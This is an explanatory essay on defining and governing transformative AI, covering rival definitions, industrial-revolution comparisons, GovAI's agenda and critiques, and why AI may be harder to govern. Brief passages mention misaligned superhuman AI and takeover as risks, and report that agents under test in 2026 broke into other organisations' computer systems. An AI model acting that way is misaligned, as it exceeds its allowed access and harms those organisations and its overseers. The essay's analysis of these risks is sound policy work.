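# Governing transformative AI: the political problem of AI on the scale of the industrial revolution

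## What is transformative AI?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on the world would match or exceed those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term describes AI's effects, while two related terms describe its abilities. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as people can, and superintelligence is AI vastly better than people at all important tasks. An AGI might have little effect if it cost more to run than the staff it could replace, and a system that couldn't follow ordinary conversation could still transform the economy if it were good enough at chemistry and physics.

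The term "transformative AI" comes from philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), wanted to know how high the stakes of a cause could be. He asked which developments had mattered most in history and whether anything in the field under review could compare. He expected the answer to be no for most fields but thought it might be yes for AI. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) therefore defined transformative AI as AI that "precipitates a transition comparable to" the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a more significant one.

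That wording leaves a good deal to the judgement of whoever applies it, as he admitted. He therefore added a longer definition, under which any one of the following would be enough:

- AI that could do everything human scientists do, with no human help, in developing some other technology, where that technology goes on to drive a transition of this size;
- AI that could do the tasks behind most of the full-time jobs that existed in 2016, or behind more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at about the cost of human workers;
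- surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology with AI at its centre, if it became the main driver of such a transition.

If a system could do most of the world's paid work but every government banned it, it would meet the longer definition but not the shorter one. This is because the longer definition's entry on jobs gains precision by returning to what a system could do. Karnofsky thought the risk of such a mismatch was small, since a system that met the longer definition would quite likely meet the shorter one too.

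He wanted a looser term than AGI or superintelligence because he saw many routes to such a transition, and only some involve replicating the human mind. One of his examples is a system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did. Another is a large advance in surveillance, since AI reduces the labour needed to interpret large amounts of data. He wrote that whether the surveillance case would count depends on how it develops.

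### Other places to set the bar

In the research agenda *AI Governance* (2018), the political scientist Allan Dafoe set a lower threshold, using the term for advanced AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". He noted that other writers applied it to everything from the routine reorganisation of an industry to changes on the scale of the industrial revolution, which he called revolutionary impacts. He deliberately chose a meaning between the two because most work on the effects of AI does not concern revolutionary impacts, and he wanted his field to learn from that work and contribute to it. He also wanted researchers to watch for small beginnings, since the first domesticated plants and the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people who saw them. He conceded that a wide term may draw attention away from the largest effects.

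In 2019, Dafoe set a higher bar when he and Baobao Zhang wrote of AI systems whose long-term impacts may be as profound as the industrial revolution. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) compared this definition with three others, judged all four ambiguous, and proposed sorting cases into levels.

Every level in their scheme involves "practically irreversible" change, meaning change that no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo. Their example is electricity, because removing it now would disrupt health care and trade so badly that many people would die. The levels differ in breadth (how many parts of life the change reaches) and extremity (how large the change is for its time).

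Narrowly transformative AI permanently changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. Transformative AI, without a qualifier, affects most important parts of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. Economists call such inventions general purpose technologies because they begin with much room for improvement, spread widely, have many uses and lead to further inventions in other fields. Radically transformative AI would alter the measures historians use to track human progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Karnofsky's "transformative AI" therefore corresponds to Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's "radically transformative AI", and a reader who assumes they use the term in the same way will misjudge the size of the claim.

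Usage has not settled since. *Introduction to “The Economics of Transformative AI”* opens the proceedings of a September 2025 conference held by the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American network of economists. It starts from AI with a certain level of ability, one that matches or exceeds human cognition across virtually all domains. *Can transformative AI shape a new age for our civilization?* (2024) praises the term's breadth but adopts "Broadly Capable AI" instead, arguing that nobody agrees about the existing labels.

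The definitions of transformative AI diverge widely in how they would classify an AI system that halved the cost of discovering new drugs and that drug companies everywhere adopted.

| Definition | Does the system qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | No | It is able in one field only |
| Karnofsky, short definition | No | Cheaper drug discovery would not by itself remake civilisation |
| Karnofsky, longer definition | No | Human scientists still do part of the work, and new drugs would not drive a transition of that size |
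| Dafoe | Arguable | If the new drugs add many healthy years to many lives, the change in welfare might be radical |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, narrowly transformative | Probably | One sector changes for good, since no company would return to the dearer method |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, transformative | No | Most of life outside medicine stays as it was |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, radically transformative | No | The long-run measures of progress barely move |

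Luke Muehlhauser reports in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* that a universal cure for cancer would add only 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States, and less on average elsewhere. Life expectancy worldwide has risen by about 36 years since the industrial revolution. This is why the table does not count the system as transformative, even though it would save a great many lives. It would count if it could also do the whole job of a research scientist, unaided, in most branches of science.

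### What the industrial revolution changed

Muehlhauser, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, had found that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* he attributes this to the popular phrase "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something far smaller. His longer review describes what the first industrial revolution involved.

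Historians usually place the industrial revolution in Britain between about 1760 and 1830. The economist J. Bradford DeLong estimates that world output per person stayed between about 90 and 200 dollars from ancient times until 1800, then reached 300 by 1850, 679 by 1900 and 6,539 by 2000. These figures are in 1990 international dollars, which adjust for prices across countries and years. They imply that output per person grew by roughly 0.8 per cent a year in the first half of the nineteenth century, 1.6 per cent in the second half and 2.3 per cent in the twentieth century, after millennia in which the long-run rate was close to zero.

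Income estimates for 1800 are rough. DeLong's series makes the average person of 2000 more than thirty times richer than the average person of 1800. The economic historian Gregory Clark, in a chapter that circulates among students as *Text for class 3* (2022), puts even the richest modern economies at only ten to twenty times the 1800 average. These estimates conflict, but both imply a far larger change than any earlier one.

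Life expectancy at birth was around 30 years in every region of the pre-modern world. The global average may have moved by about five years over the centuries, and the later gain was seven times as large. For energy, Muehlhauser uses the historian Ian Morris's estimates of energy capture per person in the leading regions of the West and the East. Morris points out in *Prosperity in the very long run* that a person needs roughly 2,000 kilocalories a day to stay alive. A society can use whatever it captures above that for other purposes. His estimates rise slowly for thousands of years and then steeply from just after 1800. No comparable series exists for the world as a whole, where the rise was presumably less steep.

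Other major events in recorded history barely show on these curves. Muehlhauser estimates that the Black Death killed about 9.7 per cent of the world's people and the Second World War about 2.9 per cent, but neither had a lasting effect on the trend in any of his measures. The agricultural revolution may be the only event of comparable importance, but it happened mostly before written records began.

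All this took a long time. The curves turned between about 1800 and 1880, some decades after the first factories, and on DeLong's figures more than nine-tenths of the rise in income between 1800 and 2000 came after 1900. Nicholas Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, finds that steam and electricity also had large effects on productivity only after a substantial lag. In his view the essence of the industrial revolution was a new method of invention, not rapid productivity growth in the short run. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) treats AI as a probable general purpose technology and a new method of invention, whose full effects will come only once economies reorganise around it. AI may move faster than steam did, but judging whether it will requires forecasts of the pace of progress.

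### Can anyone recognise it in advance?

The definition compares AI with the industrial revolution but does not specify what to compare, a complaint Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone make about Karnofsky's wording. Income figures show why this matters. World income per person grew by about half between 1800 and 1850 and nearly tenfold between 1900 and 2000. Measured by the amount of growth, the age of electricity and computers has already surpassed the industrial revolution proper, and a critic could argue that ordinary software matches transformative AI. If the measure is instead a change in the long-run growth trend, nothing since the nineteenth century qualifies.

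The industrial revolution may not have been a break from earlier trends. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* reports that, on a graph of the size of the world economy against the time it took to double, the industrial revolution falls almost exactly on the existing trend. AI Impacts calls this analysis very crude and says it has no considered view. If the result held up, the industrial revolution would be one stage in a long acceleration, and a "comparable" transition would be harder still to identify. Muehlhauser assumes that the industrial revolution caused the changes he charts, but he calls that assumption quite plausibly wrong.

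The word "precipitates" in the definition is also ambiguous, according to the forum post *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, since years may pass between a system's arrival and its effects. Convergence Analysis' *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk* likewise distinguishes the date when developers build transformative AI from the date when society changes. In the first year, observers can therefore only forecast a system's effects. They can be confident only afterwards, as with steam, so Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define their levels by the potential for change.

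Terms based on ability have the same problem. Amelia Hardy, a computer scientist at Stanford, says in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* that every available test of AI ability is flawed. By 2026, serious people disagreed about whether AGI already existed.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord replies to this line of objection with an analogy about hikers climbing to a peak above the clouds. They cannot name the step at which they enter the cloud, because the mist thickens gradually, but they were still right to pack ropes for the poor visibility and cameras for the view. The idea of entering the cloud helped them plan at the foot of the mountain, though it was less useful once they were in the mist. Ord similarly treats transformative AI as the point at which changes become civilisational in scale, which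 he chooses because most plans need to produce results before then. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if it had the wrong aims, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress.

In the forum discussion of *Broad Timelines*, a reader asked Ord how anyone could distinguish the permanently unemployable from the merely unemployed, and predicted that milestones like these would become less useful as they got closer. Ord agreed that his examples are vague and might not coincide, but said he knew of no precise, checkable substitute that would serve the same purpose.

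His answer is useful for planning. A government deciding whether to train inspectors or open talks with a rival needs an idea of the stakes and of how much time it may have, and a blurred threshold gives it both. It is much less useful for drafting rules. If a statute's duties began "when AI becomes transformative", a court would have nothing to measure, and by the time economists agreed that the moment had passed, the duties would come too late. Rule-makers have to tie obligations to something they can observe at the time.

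### Some basic terms

AI governance means the norms, laws, policies and organisations that shape how people build and use AI. An institution is any lasting set of rules or arrangements that guides behaviour, so the term covers unwritten norms among researchers as well as ministries and treaties. Dafoe describes the gravest risks of AI as externalities, or effects of one party's actions on others who had no say in them, and stresses that these would cross borders and generations.

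Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, are the parties whose actions matter most. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Training and running AI takes compute, or processing power, which engineers often count in floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Dafoe assigns this technical task to the separate field of AI safety. He gives governance the question of whether the people who build and use these systems have the incentives, time and resources to align them properly.

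## How does the Centre for the Governance of AI frame the problem?

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a research non-profit with its main office in London that advises governments and AI companies. According to GovAI, it succeeded a research group started at Yale in 2016 and a programme started at Oxford in 2017. Dafoe founded the centre in 2018 inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom led work on humanity's long-term prospects. On its early *About us* page, GovAI described its focus as "the political challenges arising from transformative AI". The challenges are political because even if engineers learn how to build a safe system, their company may feel it can't take the time to do so, or their country may expect a rival to go ahead anyway.

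GovAI left Oxford because DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, offered Dafoe a senior role in 2021. The university said he could not hold both posts, and the centre's status as part of Oxford depended on his position there. GovAI became a non-profit, and another charity acted as its legal host for a time. Its first full year as an independent organisation was 2025.

GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports 40 full-time staff at the end of 2025, up from about 30 a year earlier, and spending of $11.9 million, almost twice the 2024 figure. About 18,000 people applied for its three-month fellowships in 2025. Either 74 or 81 took part, since the group's count differs between pages. About 60 per cent of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish.

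Many of these people now work where officials and companies make decisions about AI. Former fellows and visiting researchers work at Anthropic, DeepMind and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Jade Leung, an affiliate when GovAI relaunched as a non-profit, was by late 2025 the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer and the British prime minister's adviser on AI. Markus Anderljung, who directs GovAI's research, helped draft the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as a vice-chair. Philanthropists, chiefly Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), fund GovAI.

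### The 2018 agenda

Dafoe begins his research agenda with a scenario in which a leading AI company sees signs of a breakthrough and concludes that, with a big push, it could develop superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months in strategic fields such as lie detection, the manipulation of social networks, cyber operations, persuasion, engineering and AI research itself. The company does not know which ability will come first, how several modest abilities might combine into a transformative one, or how hard it will be to build the systems safely. Dafoe defines the AI governance problem as preparing for this moment and for the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI. The preparation has to come early, because 6 to 24 months is less time than the European Union took to pass its AI Act.

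He divides the research into three clusters and compares them to the work of planning a city. The technical landscape covers what is possible and at what cost, as planners would need to know the price and strength of steel. AI politics covers what the parties want and how they might harm one another, as planners would need to understand developers, residents and businesses. Ideal governance covers what everyone would build if they could cooperate, which for a city means a master plan. The clusters depend on each other. For example, whether outsiders can observe that a system is safe is a technical question, but rival states can't agree to inspect each other until somebody answers it.

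The agenda names four sources of catastrophe:

- **Robust totalitarianism.** Lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and sensors everywhere could shift power from the public to leaders, and make democracies easier to capture.
- **Great-power war.** AI could give a large advantage to whoever strikes first, or shift the balance of power so fast that a state prefers war now to weakness later. It could also speed up a crisis beyond what people can manage.
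- **Misaligned systems.** Developers could build broadly superhuman AI that does not share human values, which could end in human extinction. Dafoe thinks this much likelier if companies or countries are racing, since safety work takes time and money.
- **Value erosion from competition.** Even if the world avoids the other three, competitors may have to keep giving up things they care about in order to keep their wealth and power.

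Dafoe sees all four as externalities. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a developer expects to gain $10 billion from releasing a system that has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and the disaster would cost the world $100 trillion. The expected harm is $1 trillion, a hundred times the gain. But the developer can't lose more than it owns. If it is worth $500 billion, its own expected loss is $5 billion, so release looks profitable and even careful, well-informed managers could decide to go ahead.

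Value erosion fits the label less well, because each competitor also gives up things it values. It is closer to a trap in which all the competitors would prefer joint restraint but none can risk going first.

Dafoe concludes from this reading that the right institutions are plausibly close to necessary and sufficient for dealing with these risks. Necessity is easier to accept than sufficiency. If nobody finds a way to align superhuman systems, even good rules will not make them safe, and the institutions would need the power to stop anyone from building them until someone does.

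### Harm without a culprit

In a 2020 essay, Dafoe describes two other pictures of the future besides the superhuman company of the 2018 scenario. He calls that familiar picture the superintelligence perspective. It centres on one or a few AI agents far more capable than any human, and it makes most sense if progress is sudden. Its governance problems are how to stop developers from cutting corners as they compete, and who should control the winning system and share out its benefits.

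In the ecology perspective, many AI systems, some like agents and others more like services or corporations, together exceed what people can do, and no single system dominates. Dafoe's examples are the economist Robin Hanson's *Age of Em*, in which machine workers displace humans economically with no single moment of takeover, and the engineer Eric Drexler's account of many narrow superhuman services. The general-purpose-technology perspective, which Dafoe considers closest to the views of most economists and policy analysts, does not assume a superhuman agent. Ordinary improvements in sensors, robotics and data processing could be enough to change the distribution of income, the reach of surveillance and the balance of power between states.

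These pictures draw attention to different harms. People who worry about superintelligence usually sort risks into misuse, where someone uses AI to do wrong, and accidents, where a system causes harm that its developers could have foreseen or prevented. In both cases a particular person or group could have averted the harm. Dafoe adds structural risk, which comes from the incentives and circumstances around a technology. His example is the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombing and climate change, all of which are hard to trace to one negligent engineer or malicious buyer.

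For example, if AI gets better at processing satellite images and data from undersea sensors, one state may find it easier to locate another's nuclear forces. The other state then has reason to fear a first strike and to make its weapons ready to launch faster. Every analyst and programmer involved may have worked carefully and legally, so a court would have no defendant. Only the states themselves could lower the danger, by giving each other less reason to fear an attack.

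Because structural risk requires no culprit and no single cause, almost any bad outcome can be called structural after the fact. The concept is most useful when an analyst can name the incentive beforehand and say what would change it.

In the same essay, Dafoe described a "product model" of research, in which a study is worth funding for the answer it produces, as with research on a vaccine. He guessed that about 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research comes instead from the expertise, contacts and credibility that researchers build up while doing it, because nobody can write the plan in advance. He predicted that any detailed blueprint for the international control of AI, written many years ahead, was almost certain to fail. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped scientists see the need for international control, but the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended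 on espionage, allied interests and the characters of individual officials. Research can, however, prepare people who understand the subject and whom decision-makers trust. GovAI's large fellowship programme fits this view, though the 80 per cent is one person's estimate, from someone then running such a programme.

### Three lenses

In his chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Dafoe looks for the mechanisms behind AI's effects. He offers three lenses, each grouping AI with a class of older inventions, and asks readers to treat the resulting claims as hypotheses.

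As a general purpose technology, AI should behave somewhat like steam or electricity. Such technologies make economies grow, and in principle the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. They also destroy livelihoods that depend on older methods, and people who expect to lose may fight the change in advance. States compete for these technologies because no great power can do without them. Arms control is hard because the same technology has both peaceful and military uses.

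As an information technology, AI should tend towards market concentration. A company that sells digital services spends a great deal on developing a product and very little on serving each additional customer, which gives large firms an advantage. Consumption may still become more equal, because information is hard to keep to oneself. Dafoe notes that a billionaire uses much the same navigation apps and social media as a person on the median wage. Information technology also shifts power within organisations. The telegraph and radio took away much of the freedom of ambassadors and ship captains, and autonomous weapons could let a commander act without officers who might refuse to shoot civilians.

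Part of this argument is now out of date. Dafoe wrote that training a model often costs orders of magnitude more than running one copy of it. Developers have since found that models do better when they use more compute on each question, a practice called inference scaling, which Toby Ord examined in a 2025 GovAI paper. If each answer becomes expensive, serving one more customer is no longer nearly free. Large firms may still win, but access to compute would be a bigger part of the reason.

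The third lens treats AI as an intelligence technology, meaning anything that improves the ability of a person or organisation to solve cognitive problems. Other examples include the abacus, market prices, bureaucracies and a military general staff. Dafoe thinks this lens is the least developed in the literature and arguably the most revealing, because people already know what it is like to depend on something that may not share their aims. His examples of agents escaping their principals' control are the accounting fraud at Enron and President Kennedy's struggles with his military chiefs during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Societies have responded with audits, whistleblowers, elections and civilian command, which still sometimes fail. As AI makes companies, armies and governments more capable, Dafoe expects the problem of controlling AI to become entangled with the older problem of controlling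 powerful organisations.

### The test of institutional fit

To judge whether existing institutions can handle AI's effects, Dafoe starts from an externality, asks who it affects, and then checks whether some institution has six things: a remit over the places affected, a remit over the issue, a political remit (it legitimately represents those with a stake), technical competence, institutional competence, and enough influence to change behaviour.

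Dafoe's worked example is self-driving cars, which he chose because the subject is not very politicised. The main externality is the effect of driving software on other road users. Traffic safety agencies are presumably suited to regulating it, since they already regulate vehicles. They would have to learn some new things, such as how to judge software in simulators, how to guard against someone hacking an entire fleet, and what data makers should share after a crash. Courts would have to divide liability between makers and users. All of this extends work that these bodies already do. He adds that the trolley problem, the puzzle of whom a car should hit when it must hit someone, has received far more attention than its importance warrants.

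Dafoe does not run the test on a frontier model, but the same six checks apply, and the results are much worse.

| What a body needs | Self-driving cars | A frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Remit over the places affected | Mostly present: crashes happen on one country's roads | Missing: people in many countries use a model, and may copy or steal it |
| Remit over the issue | Present: traffic agencies already regulate vehicles | Fragmentary: medical or financial regulators cover uses in their own sectors, and few bodies cover the model itself |
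| Political remit | Mostly present: drivers, pedestrians and makers can all press the same government | Weak: foreigners and future generations share the risk without a vote |
| Technical competence | Within reach: crash statistics, simulators and test tracks | Scarce: few specialists can test for dangerous abilities, and the worst outcomes have no track record |
| Institutional competence | Present: agencies have long practice in setting standards | Young: the specialised bodies are a few years old |
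| Influence | Strong: an agency can keep a car off the road | Contested: a government that restrains its own firms may fear helping a rival's |

No single gap in the right-hand column would be fatal, but the bodies that have one of the necessary qualities tend to lack another. The UK's AI Security Institute employs people who can test frontier models, but it has no statutory power to stop a release. The European Union has legal authority over general-purpose models on its market, but the leading developers train theirs elsewhere, and no organisation has a worldwide remit.

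According to Dafoe, it is harder to adapt to a new problem the further it lies from any competent and legitimate institution, and even clear public benefits may not be enough to make adaptation happen. He cites a plan to make old books available free in digital form at local libraries. A party was ready to scan them, but Congress did not update copyright law, and the Department of Justice was uneasy about a legal settlement that would have let only one firm do it. Adaptation is even harder when an issue touches a deep political conflict, because the parties then fight about the conflict instead of the issue. He considers rivalry between great powers the hardest case, since no authority stands above them.

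The test is good for diagnosing which quality a body lacks, but it cannot show who would want to supply that quality, or why a state or company that benefits from the gap would let anyone fill it.

### What GovAI works on now

GovAI's description of its purpose has changed since the Oxford years. By 2025, GovAI's website described the central focus of its research as "threats that general-purpose AI systems may pose to security". In the annual report, the executive director, Ben Garfinkel, assumes that AI will transform the world and asks how governments, companies and others can steer the change. He adds that many of them lack basic information, such as how much AI raises productivity or whether it makes any form of terrorism easier.

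The projects of 2025 mostly try to supply that sort of information. Luca Righetti, who set up the threat-modelling team, asked what a dangerous test result would mean for the world. He assumed that AI raised the share of science graduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack. On his model, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. That implies roughly 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six specialists and five experienced forecasters reached similar median figures, with wide uncertainty. The method is more useful than the numbers, because anyone who disagrees can see which assumption to change.

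Other teams work on the following subjects:

- **Risk management.** Researchers study how companies design their safety frameworks (published policies that tie dangerous abilities to safeguards) and how outsiders could check that companies follow them.
- **US policy and infrastructure.** Amelia Michael compared the cost of a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States and the United Arab Emirates and found the totals similar, which suggests that American firms build in the Emirates for reasons other than cheapness.
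- **Economics.** One study found that language models could directly affect an average of 17 per cent of the tasks that US firms' workers do, or 47 per cent if firms partly built the models into their software. A randomised trial on legal work found productivity gains of 34 to 140 per cent on most tasks.
- **AI agents.** These are systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as buying goods online. Alan Chan and colleagues propose shared technical systems that would tie an agent to an accountable person, shape its dealings with others, and detect and remedy harm.

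This work is narrower and more practical than the 2018 agenda. Most of it would belong to Dafoe's technical landscape, or to the part of politics that concerns companies and single governments. The 2025 publications cover ideal governance least, and the closest is a paper on sharing AI's benefits between countries. The plans for 2026 move back towards the original scenario, with research on what happens when AI automates AI research and on how states use AI for military purposes.

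GovAI publishes its recommendations mostly as papers by named researchers rather than as a single program. Together, the papers recommend that states develop expertise and provide continuing oversight. One proposes a flexible, principles-based British regulator for advanced AI. Peter Wills argues that regulators should supervise frontier developers continuously, roughly as they do banks, so that rules can change with the technology. Sam Manning wants the US Department of Labor to better measure AI's effects on work. GovAI asks less of states on AI agents because it considers private firms well placed to build most of the necessary systems.

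The researchers want companies to disclose information that outsiders can use. They think developers should report their tests for chemical and biological risks to a common standard, and accept reports of flaws from independent researchers. Developers that publish a model spec, a document describing how a model should behave, should also explain how they make the model follow it and how often it does. In a survey that GovAI's Jonas Freund led with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, experts generally agreed that several parties should set the thresholds for advanced systems, which would mean that companies don't decide alone how much risk is acceptable.

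### Other framings

Other groups divide the subject differently. In *Advanced AI Governance* (2023), a literature review for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas sorts work by how close it comes to a decision. Some of it clarifies the problem, some identifies options (which actors matter, what levers they hold and how to influence them), and some recommends policies. Officials can use these categories to see how far the research has got, whereas Dafoe's clusters help researchers choose what to study. LawAI's publications deal with the legal means of governing AI. Recent titles cover free-speech objections to transparency laws, protection for whistleblowers in California, and the use of the annual US defence bill to pass AI rules.

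In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought argue that AI able to speed up research could drive a century's worth of technological progress in a few years. Governments would then have to make a series of decisions that are hard to reverse, about new weapons, autocrats with access to AI, and whether digital minds deserve moral consideration. While GovAI's current projects examine what officials need to know about the systems of the next year or two, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask which questions will come too fast for the usual procedures, including some that most officials would find outlandish today.

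The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, at the university GovAI left, does a lot of work on how rivals could check on one another. Its 2026 papers include one on making chip manufacture verifiable and one on monitoring data passing in and out of AI computing clusters without relying on processors that both sides trust. This research concerns what a worldwide body would need in order to do its job, in the areas where Dafoe's test shows that one is missing.

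### Criticisms and replies

One complaint is that this field attends to extreme and speculative risks at the expense of existing harms, such as biased decisions in courts and hiring. Dafoe anticipated this in 2018, writing that his focus did not imply that extreme dangers were likely, or even that they were the most important. He chose them because they often need earlier attention, markets are less likely to deal with them, and he was writing for people who already gave priority to extreme stakes, including many in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In the Handbook he calls the supposed conflict between present and extreme risks unhelpful and often misplaced. He wants "scalable governance", solutions to present problems that will also help with later ones.

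Independent auditing is a plausible example of overlap, since it can uncover both a biased hiring tool and a model that helps to make weapons. But the overlap is limited, because a specialist in pandemics can't help much with parole decisions, and a group has to choose whom to hire. GovAI's growing work on jobs is a better answer to the complaint than the argument for overlap.

GovAI states on its conflicts-of-interest page that most of its funding up to that point had come from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's grants database lists about $3.4 million for GovAI in February 2025, and Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) adds a $2.8 million grant that Open Philanthropy recommended. Together these equal about half of GovAI's spending that year, although grants can cover more than one year. Open Philanthropy also reports giving $5.4 million to the Oxford initiative,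 where Ord works. Ord also sits on GovAI's board and has published with Forethought. Agreement among these groups is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected groups would be.

Funders and researchers may simply share a concern, and Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* openly states the aim of improving the outcomes of transformative AI. GovAI promises to refuse donations that might compromise its independence. But sceptics who think transformative AI is unlikely have little reason to apply to a funder with that aim, so the field may still hear from fewer of them than it should.

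In the public discussion of GovAI's move out of Oxford, a commenter argued that a GovAI co-leader on DeepMind's payroll had a severe conflict of interest, because regulation can affect the share price of Alphabet, which owns DeepMind. The commenter later withdrew a claim that Alphabet had to maximise its share price but kept the main point. A GovAI representative replied that the group planned a board without a majority from any one of industry, policy or academia, and that people with a clear conflict would step back from decisions. The rules that followed also bar people with a strong conflict from offering opinions on the matter. GovAI says it does not "currently" accept donations from for-profit organisations.

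By early 2026 Dafoe no longer appeared among GovAI's directors or senior leaders, which removes the original problem, but a subtler one remains. GovAI's researchers advise companies on their safety frameworks, assess those frameworks in public, and train people whom the same companies hire. This access gives them knowledge that outsiders lack, but recusal rules apply to individual decisions, so they do little about a general reluctance to offend future colleagues. Outsiders can best judge the result by GovAI's publications, some of which are unwelcome to companies, including its criticism of policies that let a developer relax safeguards because a competitor has.

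One could also object that Garfinkel's remark that the question is "no longer whether" AI will transform the world presents a choice as a fact. If the transformation is coming regardless, people can only discuss how to manage it, which suits the companies building AI.

Before GovAI existed, Dafoe defended a limited version of the idea that technology shapes society more than society shapes technology. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), he argued that people have choices about particular inventions, especially in the short run. Over long periods, military and economic competition narrows those choices, because societies that turn down a powerful technology tend to lose ground to those that adopt it. On this account, the pressure comes from competition, which people can sometimes limit. Dafoe notes in the Handbook that a taboo has helped to hold back the use of nuclear weapons since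 1945. In 2018 he forecast that AI would probably transform the world this century if nothing interrupted its development.

That is a fair answer to the charge of fatalism, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether interrupting AI development is feasible or wise. GovAI lists about 40 publications and other outputs for 2025, and none of them is about halting AI development.

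## Is transformative AI harder to govern than earlier technologies?

Most important technologies arrived before there were institutions to govern them. Britain had cotton mills for three decades before its first factory law, and the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan before any international body dealt with nuclear weapons. The poor fit between frontier models and existing institutions therefore doesn't by itself show that AI is unusual. All three of Dafoe's lenses compare AI with older inventions. Those who expect AI to be harder to govern usually point to six properties, some of which have clear precedents.

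### The properties that might make it harder

The first property is speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that the world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. AI's contribution hardly matters while it is small, but once it rivals the human contribution, it accounts for most of the growth in the total. They therefore forecast a century's progress within a few years, though they expect smaller gains in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

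*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* replays the last century at ten times its actual speed to show how faster technological progress would affect decisions. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. The faster pace would matter because people would not think ten times faster, and many institutions have fixed timetables. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the first COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it must give 15 days' public notice.

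Most regulators oversee a single sector, and AI's generality makes this a bigger handicap because an update to one model can change how hospitals, banks and power companies work at once. Electricity was just as general, but a change at the power station did not alter how every appliance worked. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) describes a related split for robots that run on general AI models. The company that controls the model shapes what the robots can do, while the injuries and lost jobs occur in other companies' warehouses.

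Civilian and military uses are also hard to separate. A model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software can help the hospital repair it or an attacker exploit it. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI with nuclear technology in this respect, but notes that fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, while AI models spread easily once someone releases their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It concludes that AI governance must work at "software speed" and that treaties may be too slow for this.

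Private firms develop the leading AI models, and officials learn much of what they know about the technology from those firms. Officials knew more about nuclear technology than any company did, because the US government built the atomic bomb itself and Congress made nuclear material a government monopoly in 1946. The industrial revolution was closer to AI, since private owners ran the mills.

Developers also can't fully predict how their systems will behave. They train a model and then test it to find out what it can do. In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computer systems. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) considers AI abnormal even among general purpose technologies because the companies that build it don't know some of its risks. New drugs surprise their makers too, which is why regulators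 require trials, but an AI system can also gain new abilities when a customer connects it to the internet.

AI doing AI research has no close precedent. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied coal for other steam engines, but no engine designed its successor. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) divides the view of those most alarmed by this prospect into three claims: AI will automate most of the work of building AI within a few years (recursive self-improvement), this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world soon after it arrives. Williams points out that each claim combines a direction with a speed and a scale, so someone can accept that AI will do more and more AI research but doubt that it will do most of it by 2030.

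### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that any new technology is easiest to shape at the beginning, when people do not yet know what its effects will be. By the time they know, the technology is part of daily life and much harder to change. In 2006, for example, a legislature could easily have set terms for social media, but it would have had almost no evidence to justify them. Ten years later there was more evidence, but social media companies had billions of users, and many businesses relied on those companies.

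Liu distinguishes this from the "pacing problem", the growing gap between fast technological change and slow legal change. In AI, the two problems reinforce each other. Unpredictable behaviour means harms take longer to discover, and rapid change leaves less time between discovering a harm and everyone depending on the technology that causes it.

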